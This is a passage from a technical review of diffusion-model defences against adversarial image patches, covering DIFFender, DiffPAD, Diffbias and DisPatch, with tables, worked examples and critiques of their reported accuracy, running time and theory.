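| Pitch of 15° | 36.7 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| Different distances | 35.9 | 62.1 | 73.8 |

DIFFender's accuracy stays between 73.8% and 80.9%, 11 to 19 points above Jedi's. Its benefit is largest head-on, at 52 points, and falls to 36 points at a yaw of 30°, mainly because the attack weakens as the object turns.

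The 256 frames per condition provide less evidence than 256 separate photographs would, because they show the same few objects repeatedly. One object with an awkward background could noticeably shift the average. Without results for the same objects with no patch, it is also hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the defence itself. Wei, Kang and colleagues don't say whether the printed patches were adaptive. They also tried natural-looking stickers on real objects, but they show these only as example pictures.

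### The cost to clean images

DIFFender causes Inception-v3 to misclassify 44 of the 512 unattacked images, or about one in twelve, which gives a clean accuracy of 91.4%. It causes Swin-S to misclassify one in sixteen. SAC and Jedi cause similar losses, between 6% and 8% on both classifiers, so the problem is not limited to diffusion models.

Inception-v3 gets 60 images wrong with an AdvP patch and 44 with no patch. Most of the errors that remain under AdvP may therefore have the same cause as the errors on unpatched images, although the two sets need not overlap. Because the totals are similar, better handling of harmless objects would probably help at least as much as catching more patches.

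As with the infrared images, the balance depends on how often attacks occur. If the only attack is AdvP, attacked images must make up about 9% of the total before DIFFender improves Inception-v3's overall accuracy. For RHDE, the figure is about 39%, because the defence rescues so few of those images. (The calculation ignores images that the classifier got wrong to begin with, a few of which repainting might fix by luck.)

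Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives Matter*, attribute false alarms in patch defences to a lack of semantic understanding. Their method, SATED, uses step-by-step reasoning to identify what a suspected patch is, corrects false detections and then repaints with text guidance. They report that it doubles overall localisation accuracy. The method addresses a gap in DIFFender, which has no step that checks whether a marked object belongs in the scene.

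### Running time

Wei, Kang and colleagues limit computation by running the slow restoration stage only when localisation finds a patch. They describe this approach as several times more efficient than DiffPure but don't give a time in seconds with that claim.

The number of passes through the noise predictor is a rough measure of the method's computation. Localisation takes six passes. Restoration takes 100 if it uses 50 steps with two noise estimates at each, a common arrangement for Stable Diffusion. A flagged image then takes 106 passes in total, and an unflagged one takes 6. If localisation wrongly flags 13.7% of clean images, the lowest rate consistent with the Inception-v3 results, the average clean image takes about 20 passes, of which about 14 are for unnecessary restoration.

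In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), an outside group, measured 7.98 seconds per image for DIFFender and 1.58 for SAC. They don't name the hardware or say whether every image went through restoration. JPEG compression takes 0.92 seconds in the same test, far longer than compressing one image should, so the times probably include a fixed overhead. Subtracting 0.92 from both leaves about 7.1 seconds for DIFFender and 0.7 for SAC, a tenfold difference.

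The method's running time also limits how thoroughly researchers can test it. An adaptive attack with 100 iterations has to run the defence at least 100 times per image. At eight seconds a run, attacking 512 images one at a time would take nearly five days, plus the extra time needed to compute gradients. Kang and colleagues said they used only 256 images in the preprint because of time constraints.

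### Tests by other groups

Kazoom and colleagues developed a rival method that compares parts of an image with a database of known patches, then uses a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), separate from the model under attack, to judge whether the image contains a patch. They compared their method with DIFFender on APRICOT, a collection of 873 photographs of scenes with a printed patch in them. APRICOT dates from 2019, before DIFFender existed, so nobody could have optimised its patches against DIFFender.

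With DIFFender, accuracy ranges from 65.1% for the smallest patches to 70.9% for the largest. For the same sizes, accuracy is 34.6% and 28.6% without a defence, and 45.9% and 52.8% with SAC. The rival method is most accurate, at 93.9% to 97.9%, when Google's Gemini 2.0 model also receives four examples of attacks. Without examples, Gemini's accuracy is 56.2% to 63.1%, which is lower than DIFFender's.

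That comparison probably understates what DIFFender can do. Kazoom and colleagues list it as a method that cannot use examples, although learning from a few attacked images is one of its main features. They don't say which prompts they used. If the prompts were untuned, the fair comparison is with Gemini without examples, which DIFFender outperforms.

It is also unclear what the APRICOT percentages measure. Kazoom and colleagues define accuracy on this dataset as correctly deciding whether a patch is present. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. They also report scores for JPEG compression and an undefended classifier, neither of which looks for patches. The timing experiment lists DIFFender's accuracy on a different dataset, ImageNet-Patch, as 70.9%, identical to its best score on APRICOT, but the main ImageNet-Patch results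 omit DIFFender. The APRICOT test supports the broad finding that DIFFender does better than SAC on fixed printed patches, but the exact percentages are not reliable enough to compare with those of Wei, Kang and colleagues.

Two 2026 studies tested patch defences on models that combine vision and language, but neither included DIFFender. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on OpenVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. An adversarial patch cut OpenVLA's success rate from 68.8% to zero. PAD, which finds the patch with the help of a segmentation model and blacks it out, restored the rate to 40.8%. The RECLAIM method, which uses OpenVLA's attention to choose what to cover, restored it to 52.9%.

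Speed matters much more for a robot. OpenVLA takes 0.27 seconds per decision without a defence, 0.55 with RECLAIM and 2.4 with PAD. Zhu and colleagues note that DIFFender requires both diffusion inference and prompt adaptation. At the eight seconds per image that Kazoom and colleagues measured, the longest tasks, of up to 520 decisions, would take over an hour instead of just over two minutes. Restoring only flagged images would save little time during an attack, because a patch that stays in view appears in every frame. A harmless object flagged by mistake would also slow the robot down.

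As a control in the robot test, Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of the adversarial patch and pasted the result in the same places. The undefended robot then succeeded in 69.6% of trials, so the damage came from the patch's pattern rather than the area it covered. With the shuffled patches still in place, switching on RECLAIM lowered success to 61.3%. Running DIFFender on shuffled patches would similarly show how much accuracy it loses by repainting things that are unusual but harmless.

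The other study, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), attacks vision-language models that read infrared images. Its patch succeeds 94.3% of the time without a defence, and still succeeds 24.7% of the time against an image-repair method that is given the patch's true location. DIFFender might repair the images better, but it would have to find the patch first.

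## Finding the patch from reconstruction error, without text

DiffPAD, by Fu and colleagues, uses no prompts, whereas DIFFender gets its best results with prompts tuned on attacked images. DiffPAD uses an ordinary diffusion model that works directly on pixels to rebuild the attacked image from a much smaller copy, then compares the result with the attacked image. The difference between the two is the reconstruction error, which Kang and colleagues tried first in their preprint before comparing two denoised versions instead.

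### From the image to a square mask

With the published settings, DiffPAD works like this:

1. Shrink the attacked image by a factor of four in each direction, so that 256×256 pixels become 64×64.
2. Have the diffusion model generate a full-size image that matches the small copy. This takes 20 passes through the network.
3. Subtract the result from the attacked image and compute the mean squared error.
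4. If the error is below 62, treat the image as clean and stop.
5. Otherwise, set a threshold τ = 0.066 × error + 14.90.
6. Count the pixels whose difference exceeds τ. The count is the estimated area of the patch.
7. Mark pixels again with a lower, fixed threshold of 9. Slide a square window of the estimated area across the image and keep the position that contains the most marked pixels.
8. Blank that square in the original image and inpaint it with the same diffusion model, which takes another 20 passes.

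Fu and colleagues call their error measure the mean squared error, but their printed formula divides an unsquared distance by the number of colour values. Their cut-off of 62 is only possible if the differences are squared and colours run from 0 to 255. Without squaring, the error could never exceed 0.6 on that scale, and with squaring on a scale from −1 to 1, it could never exceed 4. The cut-off corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 levels per colour value.

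In a 256×256 image, a patch 57 pixels wide covers 5% of the area. If the squared error averages 3,000 inside the patch and 40 elsewhere (both values are invented), the mean over the whole image is about 187 and the threshold τ is 27.2. If 2,600 of the patch's 3,249 pixels exceed τ, along with 640 background pixels on sharp edges, the count is 3,240, which gives a window 57 pixels wide. The estimate is right even though 649 patch pixels fell below the threshold, because almost as many background pixels exceeded it. τ therefore only has to mark about the right number of pixels, because the window search finds the position. Scattered background pixels have little effect on that search, which selects the area where marked pixels are densest.

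### Why shrinking damages the patch more than the scene

Shrinking an image by a factor of four reduces each block of 16 pixels to roughly one value. Four neighbouring pixels in a clear sky might have the grey values 100, 102, 104 and 106. Replacing them with their average, 103, changes each by at most 3. Four neighbouring pixels in an optimised patch might have the values 20, 230, 90 and 200, and replacing them with their average, 135, changes each by between 45 and 115.

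The diffusion model does much better than averaging because it has learned what sharp photographs look like. It can redraw the edge of a roof or the grain of a table quite accurately from a blurred copy. The patch's optimised pattern doesn't follow the regularities of natural images, so the model fills that area with detail that differs from the original.

Fu and colleagues based the idea on the observation that image compression makes classifiers more robust to patches. This is only indirect evidence that patches are hard to reconstruct, because it concerns the classifier's output rather than the pixels. For example, Karmon and colleagues' patches stopped working when moved by a single pixel, though a shifted patch is no harder to reconstruct than the original. The loss of detail during reconstruction is a better reason to expect a large error inside the patch.

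Gravel, foliage and small print lose a lot of detail when shrunk, so they should produce a high error even without an attack, and the method may mistake them for patches. A plain black or white sticker loses almost no detail except along its edges, so the method may miss it.

### Making the model respect what is already known

DiffPAD's diffusion model has no special training for enlarging or inpainting. Instead, the method corrects the model's one-step prediction at every step of the reverse process. Let x̂_0 be that prediction and y the small copy. DiffPAD replaces x̂_0 with the image x̃_0 that minimises

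‖shrink(x̃_0) − y‖² + η_t ‖x̃_0 − x̂_0‖²

The first term keeps the image consistent with the small copy, and the second keeps it close to the model's prediction. Fu and colleagues use a known formula that solves this exactly with Fourier transforms, so the correction needs no search. The sampler then continues from the corrected prediction at the next, lower noise level.

The weight η_t equals ᾱ_t σ² / (1 − ᾱ_t), where σ is the assumed noise in the known pixels, set to 0.001. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, η_t starts near zero and reaches only about 0.01 at the least noisy step. The small copy therefore dominates throughout, and the model fills in only what the copy doesn't determine. Because the copy preserves the scene, DiffPAD can start from pure noise and, unlike DiffPure, doesn't need a carefully chosen noise ratio.

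For inpainting, the correction is simpler:

x̃_0 = (M ⊙ y + η_t x̂_0) / (M + η_t)

Here y is the attacked image with the square blanked out, and M is 1 for visible pixels and 0 inside the square, the reverse of the masks described so far. The formula leaves visible pixels almost unchanged and replaces hidden ones with the model's prediction. Suppose η_t = 0.01 and the model predicts 0.60 for a pixel. If the pixel is visible and has the value 0.80, the result is (0.80 + 0.006) / 1.01, or about 0.798. If it is hidden, the result is 0.006 / 0.01, or 0.60, the predicted value. DiffPAD imposes the surrounding pixels through this formula, whereas the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion had to learn to use them through extra input channels.

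### What Theorem 1 bounds

Fu and colleagues support the link between error and patch size with a theorem adapted from Nie and colleagues. It states that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ b · |A| + γ · C₂ + √(e^γ − 1) · C₁

where x̂ is the attacked image after noising and denoising, and x is the clean original. |A| is the number of pixels in the patch, and b limits how much the attacker changes any one of them. γ is the total of β over the whole noising process. (Nie and colleagues define it as half the total up to the stopping point.) C₂ comes from an assumed limit on the network's output, and C₁ = √(2d + 4√(d log(1/ξ)) + 4 log(1/ξ)), where d is the number of colour values. By the triangle inequality, the distance between x̂ and the attacked image has the same bound with the first term doubled.

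The bound grows linearly with the patch's area. Fu and colleagues don't give their noise schedule, but Ho and colleagues' schedule gives a γ of 10.05. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 colour values, so C₁ is about 630 at ξ = 0.05, which makes the bound's last term about 96,000. The largest possible distance between two images scaled from −1 to 1 is the distance between solid black and solid white, which is 2√196,608, or about 887. The bound is therefore more than 100 times the largest possible distance, so it doesn't restrict how far apart the images can be.

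A different noise schedule wouldn't solve the problem. Stable Diffusion's would give a γ of about 5.3 and a last term of about 9,100. For that term alone to fall below 887, γ would have to be under about 1.1, which means stopping about a third of the way through Ho and colleagues' schedule, whereas DiffPAD runs all of it.

The other two terms are also too large. For a patch 57 pixels wide that turns black into white, b · |A| is about 11,000, although the true distance is only 197. The theorem uses the number of changed pixels, but distance grows with the square root of that number. Near the noisy end, the network's output should be close to the noise, whose norm is about 443. C₂ must be at least that, which makes the middle term about 4,500 or more.

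The bound is loose because it describes a different procedure from DiffPAD's. The proof in *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers plain noising and denoising, without the small copy that keeps DiffPAD's output close to its input. With γ near 10, the attacked image has a weight of only 0.007 at the noisy end, so the plain procedure would return an almost unrelated picture. Even a tight upper bound would not show that larger patches cause larger errors, because the actual error could stay the same while the bound rose.

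### The measured line behind the threshold

Simple arithmetic explains the link between error and area better than the theorem does. If a patch covers a share a of the image, the mean squared error is a · e_p + (1 − a) · e_b, where e_p and e_b are the average squared errors inside and outside the patch. With invented values of 3,000 for e_p and 40 for e_b, the mean is 129 for a 3% patch, 188 for 5% and 247 for 7%. For any fixed e_p and e_b, the mean is linear in a, with no assumptions about diffusion. But both values vary between images, so the mean alone isn't enough to distinguish a small patch from a busy background.

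That may be why Fu and colleagues got poor results when they estimated the area directly from the total error. Instead, they use the error to set the threshold τ, with a formula they found by experiment. They made AdvP and LaVAN patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of ImageNet images, against the classifiers ConvNeXt and Swin-V2, with 25 examples for each attack. For every image, they searched for the threshold that gave the most accurate patch area. Plotting these thresholds against the mean squared error gave roughly a straight line. They then chose its slope (0.066) and intercept (14.90) by grid search.

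The theorem relates patch area to error, so it doesn't imply this line, which relates error to the best threshold. Fu and colleagues connect the two informally by arguing that a higher threshold indicates a larger patch. But within any one image, raising the threshold marks fewer pixels. The line more likely slopes this way because images with a high total error often have more detailed backgrounds, and a higher threshold avoids marking that detail as part of the patch.

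DiffPAD requires no training or prompt tuning, but it does use attacked images to set its constants. The line is an empirical fit to two kinds of noise-like patch at three sizes, and this fit does not establish how accurate the method is outside that range.

### How well the squares fit

Fu and colleagues measure localisation by overlap, which is the area shared by the estimated and true patches divided by the area they cover together. Average overlap ranges from 80.4% to 86.7% across both attacks, both classifiers and the three patch sizes. These scores are good, since for a patch 57 pixels wide, a correctly centred square scores 86% if it is two pixels too small on every side and 87% if it is two pixels too large.

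The smaller square leaves 14% of the patch visible, while the larger one leaves none, so squares with similar overlap scores can affect the classifier differently. DIFFender enlarges its masks for this reason, but DiffPAD has no such step. Fu and colleagues take the overlap scores as support for Theorem 1. The scores are better evidence for the fitted line, although they come from the same attacks, classifiers and patch sizes that Fu and colleagues used to show it.

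### Accuracy against fixed patches

The main tests use 1,000 ImageNet images, with patches optimised against the classifier alone. DiffPAD's figures are averages over three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Target model | Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 77.1 |
| ConvNeXt | SAC | 80.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Jedi | 82.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
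| ConvNeXt | DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Swin-V2 | None | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| Swin-V2 | SAC | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Swin-V2 | Jedi | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| Swin-V2 | DiffPAD | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

Under AdvP and LaVAN, DiffPAD restores accuracy to within about two points of the undefended clean accuracy. It has the highest accuracy of the three defences in every column, but its lead is at most 2.0 points (over Jedi, under AdvP on ConvNeXt) and is 0.5 points or less in four of the eight. Good defences can differ only slightly on these tests, since even JPEG compression stops most of the fixed AdvP and LaVAN patches. GDPA lowers the undefended classifiers' accuracy by only 7 or 8 points, and DiffPAD recovers about half of that loss.

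DiffPAD lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 1.7 for Swin-V2. Inception-v3 with DiffPAD is 94.1% accurate on 512 clean images that it classifies correctly without a defence. DIFFender's reported figure is 91.4%, on a different selection of images. On 512 images, those rates correspond to about 30 and 44 errors. Fu and colleagues also report higher accuracy than DIFFender under adaptive attack, but that comparison depends heavily on how the attack was built.

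Fu and colleagues show a few clean images in which DiffPAD wrongly finds a patch. The squares it marks are small, and the repainted images look almost identical to the originals. Fu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. DiffPAD's accuracy on clean images suggests that most of these false detections are harmless, but they could still be common.

For faces, Fu and colleagues kept the same thresholds but switched to a diffusion model trained on portraits. They show one attacked photograph restored twice, with different details each time, and the classifier VGG16 recognised the person in both versions. This single example doesn't establish how often the method works on faces. The change of model indicates that the defender needs a diffusion model suited to the kind of image.

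### What each stage contributes

In the ablations, Fu and colleagues removed one stage at a time. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Version | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and rebuild the whole image only | 70.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Find the patch, no repainting | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Full DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

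The first row amounts to purification, since the rebuilt image goes straight to the classifier. It does worse than JPEG compression because rebuilding blurs the whole scene and still leaves the coarse shape of the patch. It works better against attacks that change every pixel slightly, raising Inception-v3's accuracy to 50–53%, though DiffPure reaches about 65%.

Finding the patch provides nearly all the benefit, as in DIFFender. Repainting raises accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points in three of the four tests and lowers it by 0.7 in the fourth. The average gain is one point, and repainting uses half of the network passes. Fu and colleagues also tried another way of imposing the known pixels, based on a matrix decomposition, which changed accuracy by at most half a point.

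Repainting has a clearer effect on the images themselves. Fu and colleagues measure fidelity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error) and increases as an image gets closer to the original. Attacked images score 20.7 to 22.3 decibels. DiffPAD raises this to 26.4 to 27.5, and Jedi to about 23. SAC lowers it to about 19.5, because the regions it blanks out differ from the original more than the patch does.

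An improvement of five decibels means roughly 70% less squared error, but 26.4 decibels still corresponds to a mean squared error of about 150. Nearly all of that error must be inside the square, since DiffPAD hardly changes the rest of the image. If the square covers 5% of the image, the mean squared error inside it is about 3,000, which means a typical colour value is off by about 55 levels. The repainted content looks natural but often differs greatly from what the patch covered.

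### Two diffusion runs per image

Fu and colleagues report that DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds for a 256×256 image on Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 0.27 seconds for SAC, 0.32 for Jedi and 8.59 for DiffPure. They cite DiffPAD's running time as the main obstacle to real-time use.

The DiffPAD paper also argues that its method is more efficient than DIFFender, because it needs two rounds of diffusion per image and DIFFender needs at least four. That count treats DIFFender's three localisation repeats as full rounds, but together they take only six passes through the network. DiffPAD needs 20 passes to find a patch, though it then needs only 20 more to restore the image, against perhaps 100 for DIFFender. If both methods skip restoration on images they judge to be clean, DIFFender should need fewer passes when false alarms are rare, and DiffPAD should need fewer when many images go on to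 restoration. The two networks differ in size and resolution, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to time.

### Large patches and faint ones

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tested DiffPAD and other defences on ResNet-50 with patches that cover 14% of the image. Zhang also co-wrote DiffPAD. The attacker knows the classifier but doesn't account for any defence when optimising the patch. The table shows the percentage of patched images that the classifier still labels "toaster", the attacker's target, with each defence on. A lower percentage is better.

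| Attack | SAC | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | 2.7 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| LaVAN | 3.8 | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| GDPA | 7.4 | 57.0 | 52.1 |
| Masked PGD | 11.6 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| IAP | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

A third of the ordinary AdvP patches get past DiffPAD here, although DiffPAD undid almost all of the damage from AdvP in the earlier tests. SAC, which did worse than DiffPAD in those tests, stops all but a few. Patch size is probably a cause, because the threshold line comes from patches of up to 7% and these are twice as large. With the same invented errors as before, a 14% patch would produce a mean squared error of 454 and raise τ to 45. Fewer of the patch's own pixels would exceed that threshold, so the estimated square would be too small and leave the patch's border visible. Measuring overlap at 14% would confirm or rule out this explanation.

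Masked PGD defeats DiffPAD for a different reason. It is a standard gradient attack confined to the patch, and here it may change each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. DiffPAD skips images with an error below 62, so τ is never lower than 19. Even if the diffusion model restored the original scene perfectly, a difference of 16 levels would be too small to count as part of the patch. In such an image, DiffPAD mostly counts ordinary detail instead.

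IAP is Dutta and Zhang's own attack, which produces patches that people hardly notice. It places the patch where the image is richly textured and the classifier is sensitive, then keeps each pixel's base colour and makes the largest changes where the texture hides them. Textured areas already have a high reconstruction error, so the patch hardly stands out from them. Almost every IAP patch evades all three defences in the table. Such patches are harder to use in the physical world than conspicuous ones, but they show that a region can control the classifier's output without standing out in a diffusion model's reconstruction error.

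The cut-off of 62 may also miss small patches. If a smooth background had an average squared error of 20 and a patch had an error of 3,000 (both figures are again invented), the patch would have to cover about 1.4% of the image to raise the mean to 62. A patch covering 0.5% would raise the mean by only about 15. Fu and colleagues tested no patch smaller than 3% of the image, while DIFFender's tests go down to 0.5%.

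### One square patch

DiffPAD assumes a single patch that is square or fits inside a square. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for irregular shapes such as adversarial spectacle frames.

The assumption is strict because the size of the window comes from the number of marked pixels. Even with an exact count, the window has the same area as the patch, so it can cover the whole patch only if the patch is an upright square. The window would miss about 9% of a round patch and about 17% of a square tilted by 45°. It would cover only about a third of a strip 20 pixels high and 162 wide, which has almost the same area as the 57-pixel square in the earlier example.

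Two patches cause a worse failure. If each is 40 pixels wide, the count is 3,200 and the window is again 57 pixels wide. It would cover one patch and miss the other, unless they were close together. An attacker who has read the paper can exploit this by using two stickers, without any optimisation. Removing the assumption may not be difficult, since the method already has a map of marked pixels. It could smooth and enlarge that map, as DIFFender does, but would then lose the window's protection against scattered false alarms.

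### Diffbias: following the prediction through several steps

A third method, *Diffbias* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026), is based on the observation that patches bias the diffusion model's predictions in a way that clean image regions do not. It tracks these predictions over a series of denoising steps and looks for regions where their trajectory is abnormal.

The method concentrates on the most informative steps. The choice of step matters because the one-step prediction formula multiplies any error in the noise estimate, by about 0.34 at step 100, 3.4 at step 500 and 60 at step 900 under Ho and colleagues' schedule. Even a badly estimated region is therefore reconstructed nearly correctly early in the noising process, while every region is reconstructed wrongly near the end. A patch should be easiest to tell from its surroundings somewhere in between, and the best step may depend on the image.

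Diffbias scores each region by combining two quantities named after kinetic and potential energy. By analogy with mechanics, the kinetic part presumably measures how quickly a prediction changes between steps, and the potential part how far the prediction is from where it should be. A region could then stand out because its predictions are unstable or consistently wrong. The method also weights regions by similarity and checks whether trajectories agree across widely spaced steps, to suppress false signals from the background. The same diffusion model then repaints the patch.

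Diffbias protects object detectors and was tested on INRIA (photographs of pedestrians), COCO (everyday scenes) and APRICOT. The paper reports state-of-the-art results against digital and physical patches, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. DiffPAD's published tests are on classifiers, so its results can't be compared directly with those of Diffbias.

### How the three signals differ

All three methods rely on the diffusion model handling the patch worse than the scene. DiffPAD looks for regions that the model reconstructs inaccurately, DIFFender for regions that it reconstructs inconsistently, and Diffbias for predictions that develop abnormally during denoising.

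Gravel is more likely to cause a false alarm in DiffPAD than in DIFFender, because much of the error cancels between DIFFender's two predictions. DiffPAD is better at detecting a patch that the model always turns into the same wrong texture. A flat sticker is difficult for both methods to detect.

DiffPAD can also place an edge more precisely than DIFFender, because it compares individual pixels, while each of DIFFender's latent cells covers about 8×8 pixels. It loses some of this precision by forcing the result into a square. Fu and colleagues attribute their lead over DIFFender to more exact localisation, but they had no DIFFender masks to compare. Its code was not available, so they took its scores from its paper. In Dutta and Zhang's test, DiffPAD let fewer attacks through than DIFFender in all five rows, by 13 points under LaVAN and by 1 to 5 points in the other four.

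## Regenerating the whole image to protect object detectors

Most tests of DIFFender and DiffPAD use classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a patch can change any entry in the list. DisPatch (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) protects detectors by repainting the entire image first and then working out which of the new pixels to keep.

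### Why detectors are harder to protect

Attacks on detectors have two possible goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a person with a patch on their shirt. A creating attack, also called an appearing attack, makes it report an object that doesn't exist. For example, a car might brake suddenly because its detector mistakes a printed pattern for a stop sign. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* that most defences work only against hiding attacks.

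A defence can also cause missed and false detections. Blanking out too much of a person hides them from the detector, which may also mistake the blank rectangle for an object.

An attacker can also put a patch on every person in a crowd, which defeats any method that, like DiffPAD, looks for a single region. ObjectSeeker, a defence with mathematical guarantees, assumes one patch per image. When Ma and colleagues put a patch on each person, detectors did worse with ObjectSeeker than with no defence.

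According to Lin, Zhao and colleagues, searching for the patch among the pixels that most influence the model's output works less well for detectors than for classifiers, because a patch that hides objects looks similar to ordinary background in maps of that influence.

### Mean average precision

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box (shared area divided by combined area) is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

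Suppose some images show four people in total, and the detector returns four boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. The detector finds the first two people at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4, and it misses the fourth. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

Under a hiding attack, a higher mAP means a better defence. Under a creating attack, researchers score the patch as if it were a real object, so a lower mAP is better.

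On this measure, DIFFender protects detectors less well than its results on classifiers might suggest. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine defences on 11 detectors under hiding attacks. DIFFender raised average precision for people from 30.7% to 56.2%, the smallest gain of the nine. On clean images, it lowered the score from 92.7% to 86.6%, the largest loss, according to the paper's supplement. However, DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it from the DIFFender paper.

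### Repainting in two halves

DisPatch uses a latent diffusion model trained for inpainting. It works like this:

1. Resize the image to 512×512 pixels and divide it into a checkerboard of 32×32 squares, each 16 pixels wide.
2. Hide the white squares and inpaint them, using the black squares as context.
3. Hide the black squares of the original image and inpaint them, using the white squares as context. This can run in parallel with the previous step.
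4. Combine the inpainted squares from both runs into one regenerated image.
5. At each pixel, measure the distance between the original colour and the regenerated colour.
6. Smooth the distances with a Gaussian blur.
7. Sort the pixels into two groups, one with small distances and one with large distances.
8. Replace the pixels in the large-distance group with their regenerated versions, and leave the others as they were.

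Inpainting needs some visible context, so one run can't regenerate everything. Two opposite checkerboards are enough to cover the image.

The squares are smaller than most patches. If a person's box measures 300 pixels from corner to corner, the standard patch in the tests is 60 pixels high, or nearly four squares high. Each run therefore hides only about half of the patch, and the model repaints that half using the other half as context. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may still look like a patch but say the pattern no longer works as an attack.

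DIFFender and DiffPAD try to hide the whole patch before repainting, whereas DisPatch does something closer to purification inside the patch. This works if the attack depends on fine detail, as was evidently the case for the fixed ImageNet patches that JPEG compression stopped.

### A worked example

The distance at a pixel is the Euclidean distance between two colours, each given as three values from 0 to 1. If a pixel changes from (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the distance is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.41.

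DisPatch forms the two groups with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each distance to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The boundary ends up halfway between the two means. The table shows invented, smoothed distances for a row of ten pixels with a patch on pixels 5 to 7, and for a similar row with no patch. Bold marks the pixels that DisPatch would replace.

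| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a patch | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.38** | **0.45** | **0.41** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| No patch | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | **0.10** | **0.12** | **0.11** | 0.05 | 0.04 | **0.09** |

In the first row, the group means are 0.07 and 0.41, so the boundary is at 0.24 and DisPatch replaces only the patch. In the second row, the means are 0.045 and 0.105, so the boundary falls to 0.075 and DisPatch replaces four harmless pixels.

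Nobody has to set the threshold by hand, but it depends on what else is in the image, so a conspicuous patch could prevent a fainter one from being removed. If one patch had distances near 0.8, another had distances near 0.3 and the background averaged 0.05, the threshold could be about 0.43, which would leave the second patch in place.

### Why the false marks do little harm

Clustering always puts some pixels in the large-distance group, even if the image is clean. Ma and colleagues consider this harmless because DisPatch replaces those pixels with similar ones instead of blanking them. If the model regenerates a brick wall as a slightly different brick wall, the detector should produce the same output.

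The results on clean images mostly support this. Averaged over three detectors, mAP rises from 0.939 without a defence to 0.951 with DisPatch. The DisPatch paper suggests that regeneration makes the images more like COCO, the training data for both the diffusion model and the detectors. That may be true, but a rival defence that only paints regions grey also raises mAP slightly, to 0.943.

Average recall, the share of objects found under a range of overlap requirements, falls from 0.718 to 0.705, and it falls for all three detectors. One likely reason is that the detectors still find the people but draw their boxes a little less accurately, which would hardly affect mAP at an overlap of 0.5.

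Small objects are a bigger concern, because a single square can cover one completely and inpainting may not restore it. Ma and colleagues say they can't give the fully regenerated image to the detector because regeneration may damage real objects. The same damage can reach the final image wherever clustering marks a real object. Their clean-image tests count people, most of whom are much larger than a square.

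### Two rivals, PAD and NutNet

The strongest competitors in the DisPatch tests locate patches without a diffusion model. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two properties that don't depend on what the patch looks like. First, the surroundings of a patch give little information about its content. *PAD* measures this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one small window of the image reduces uncertainty about the next. Second, a patch often differs in image quality from the rest of the picture. *PAD* detects this by recompressing the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and measuring how much each area changes.

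PAD combines the two maps and keeps the highest fifth of the values. It then removes scattered spots, which leaves many clean images almost unchanged. Finally, PAD uses Segment Anything, a general model that outlines every region in an image. If the remaining values cover more than half of an outlined region, PAD paints the region black.

Like DiffPAD, NutNet (Lin, Zhao and colleagues) detects patches by their reconstruction error, but it uses a small autoencoder with about 5,000 weights. It cuts a 416×416 image into 1,024 blocks and passes each through the autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce clean blocks and to turn blocks with pasted-in noise into more noise, so that it doesn't simply learn to copy its input. A pixel is masked only if its own error and the average error of its block both exceed fixed thresholds. NutNet fills the masked pixels with grey and adds about 8% to the detector's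 running time.

### Tests with hidden people

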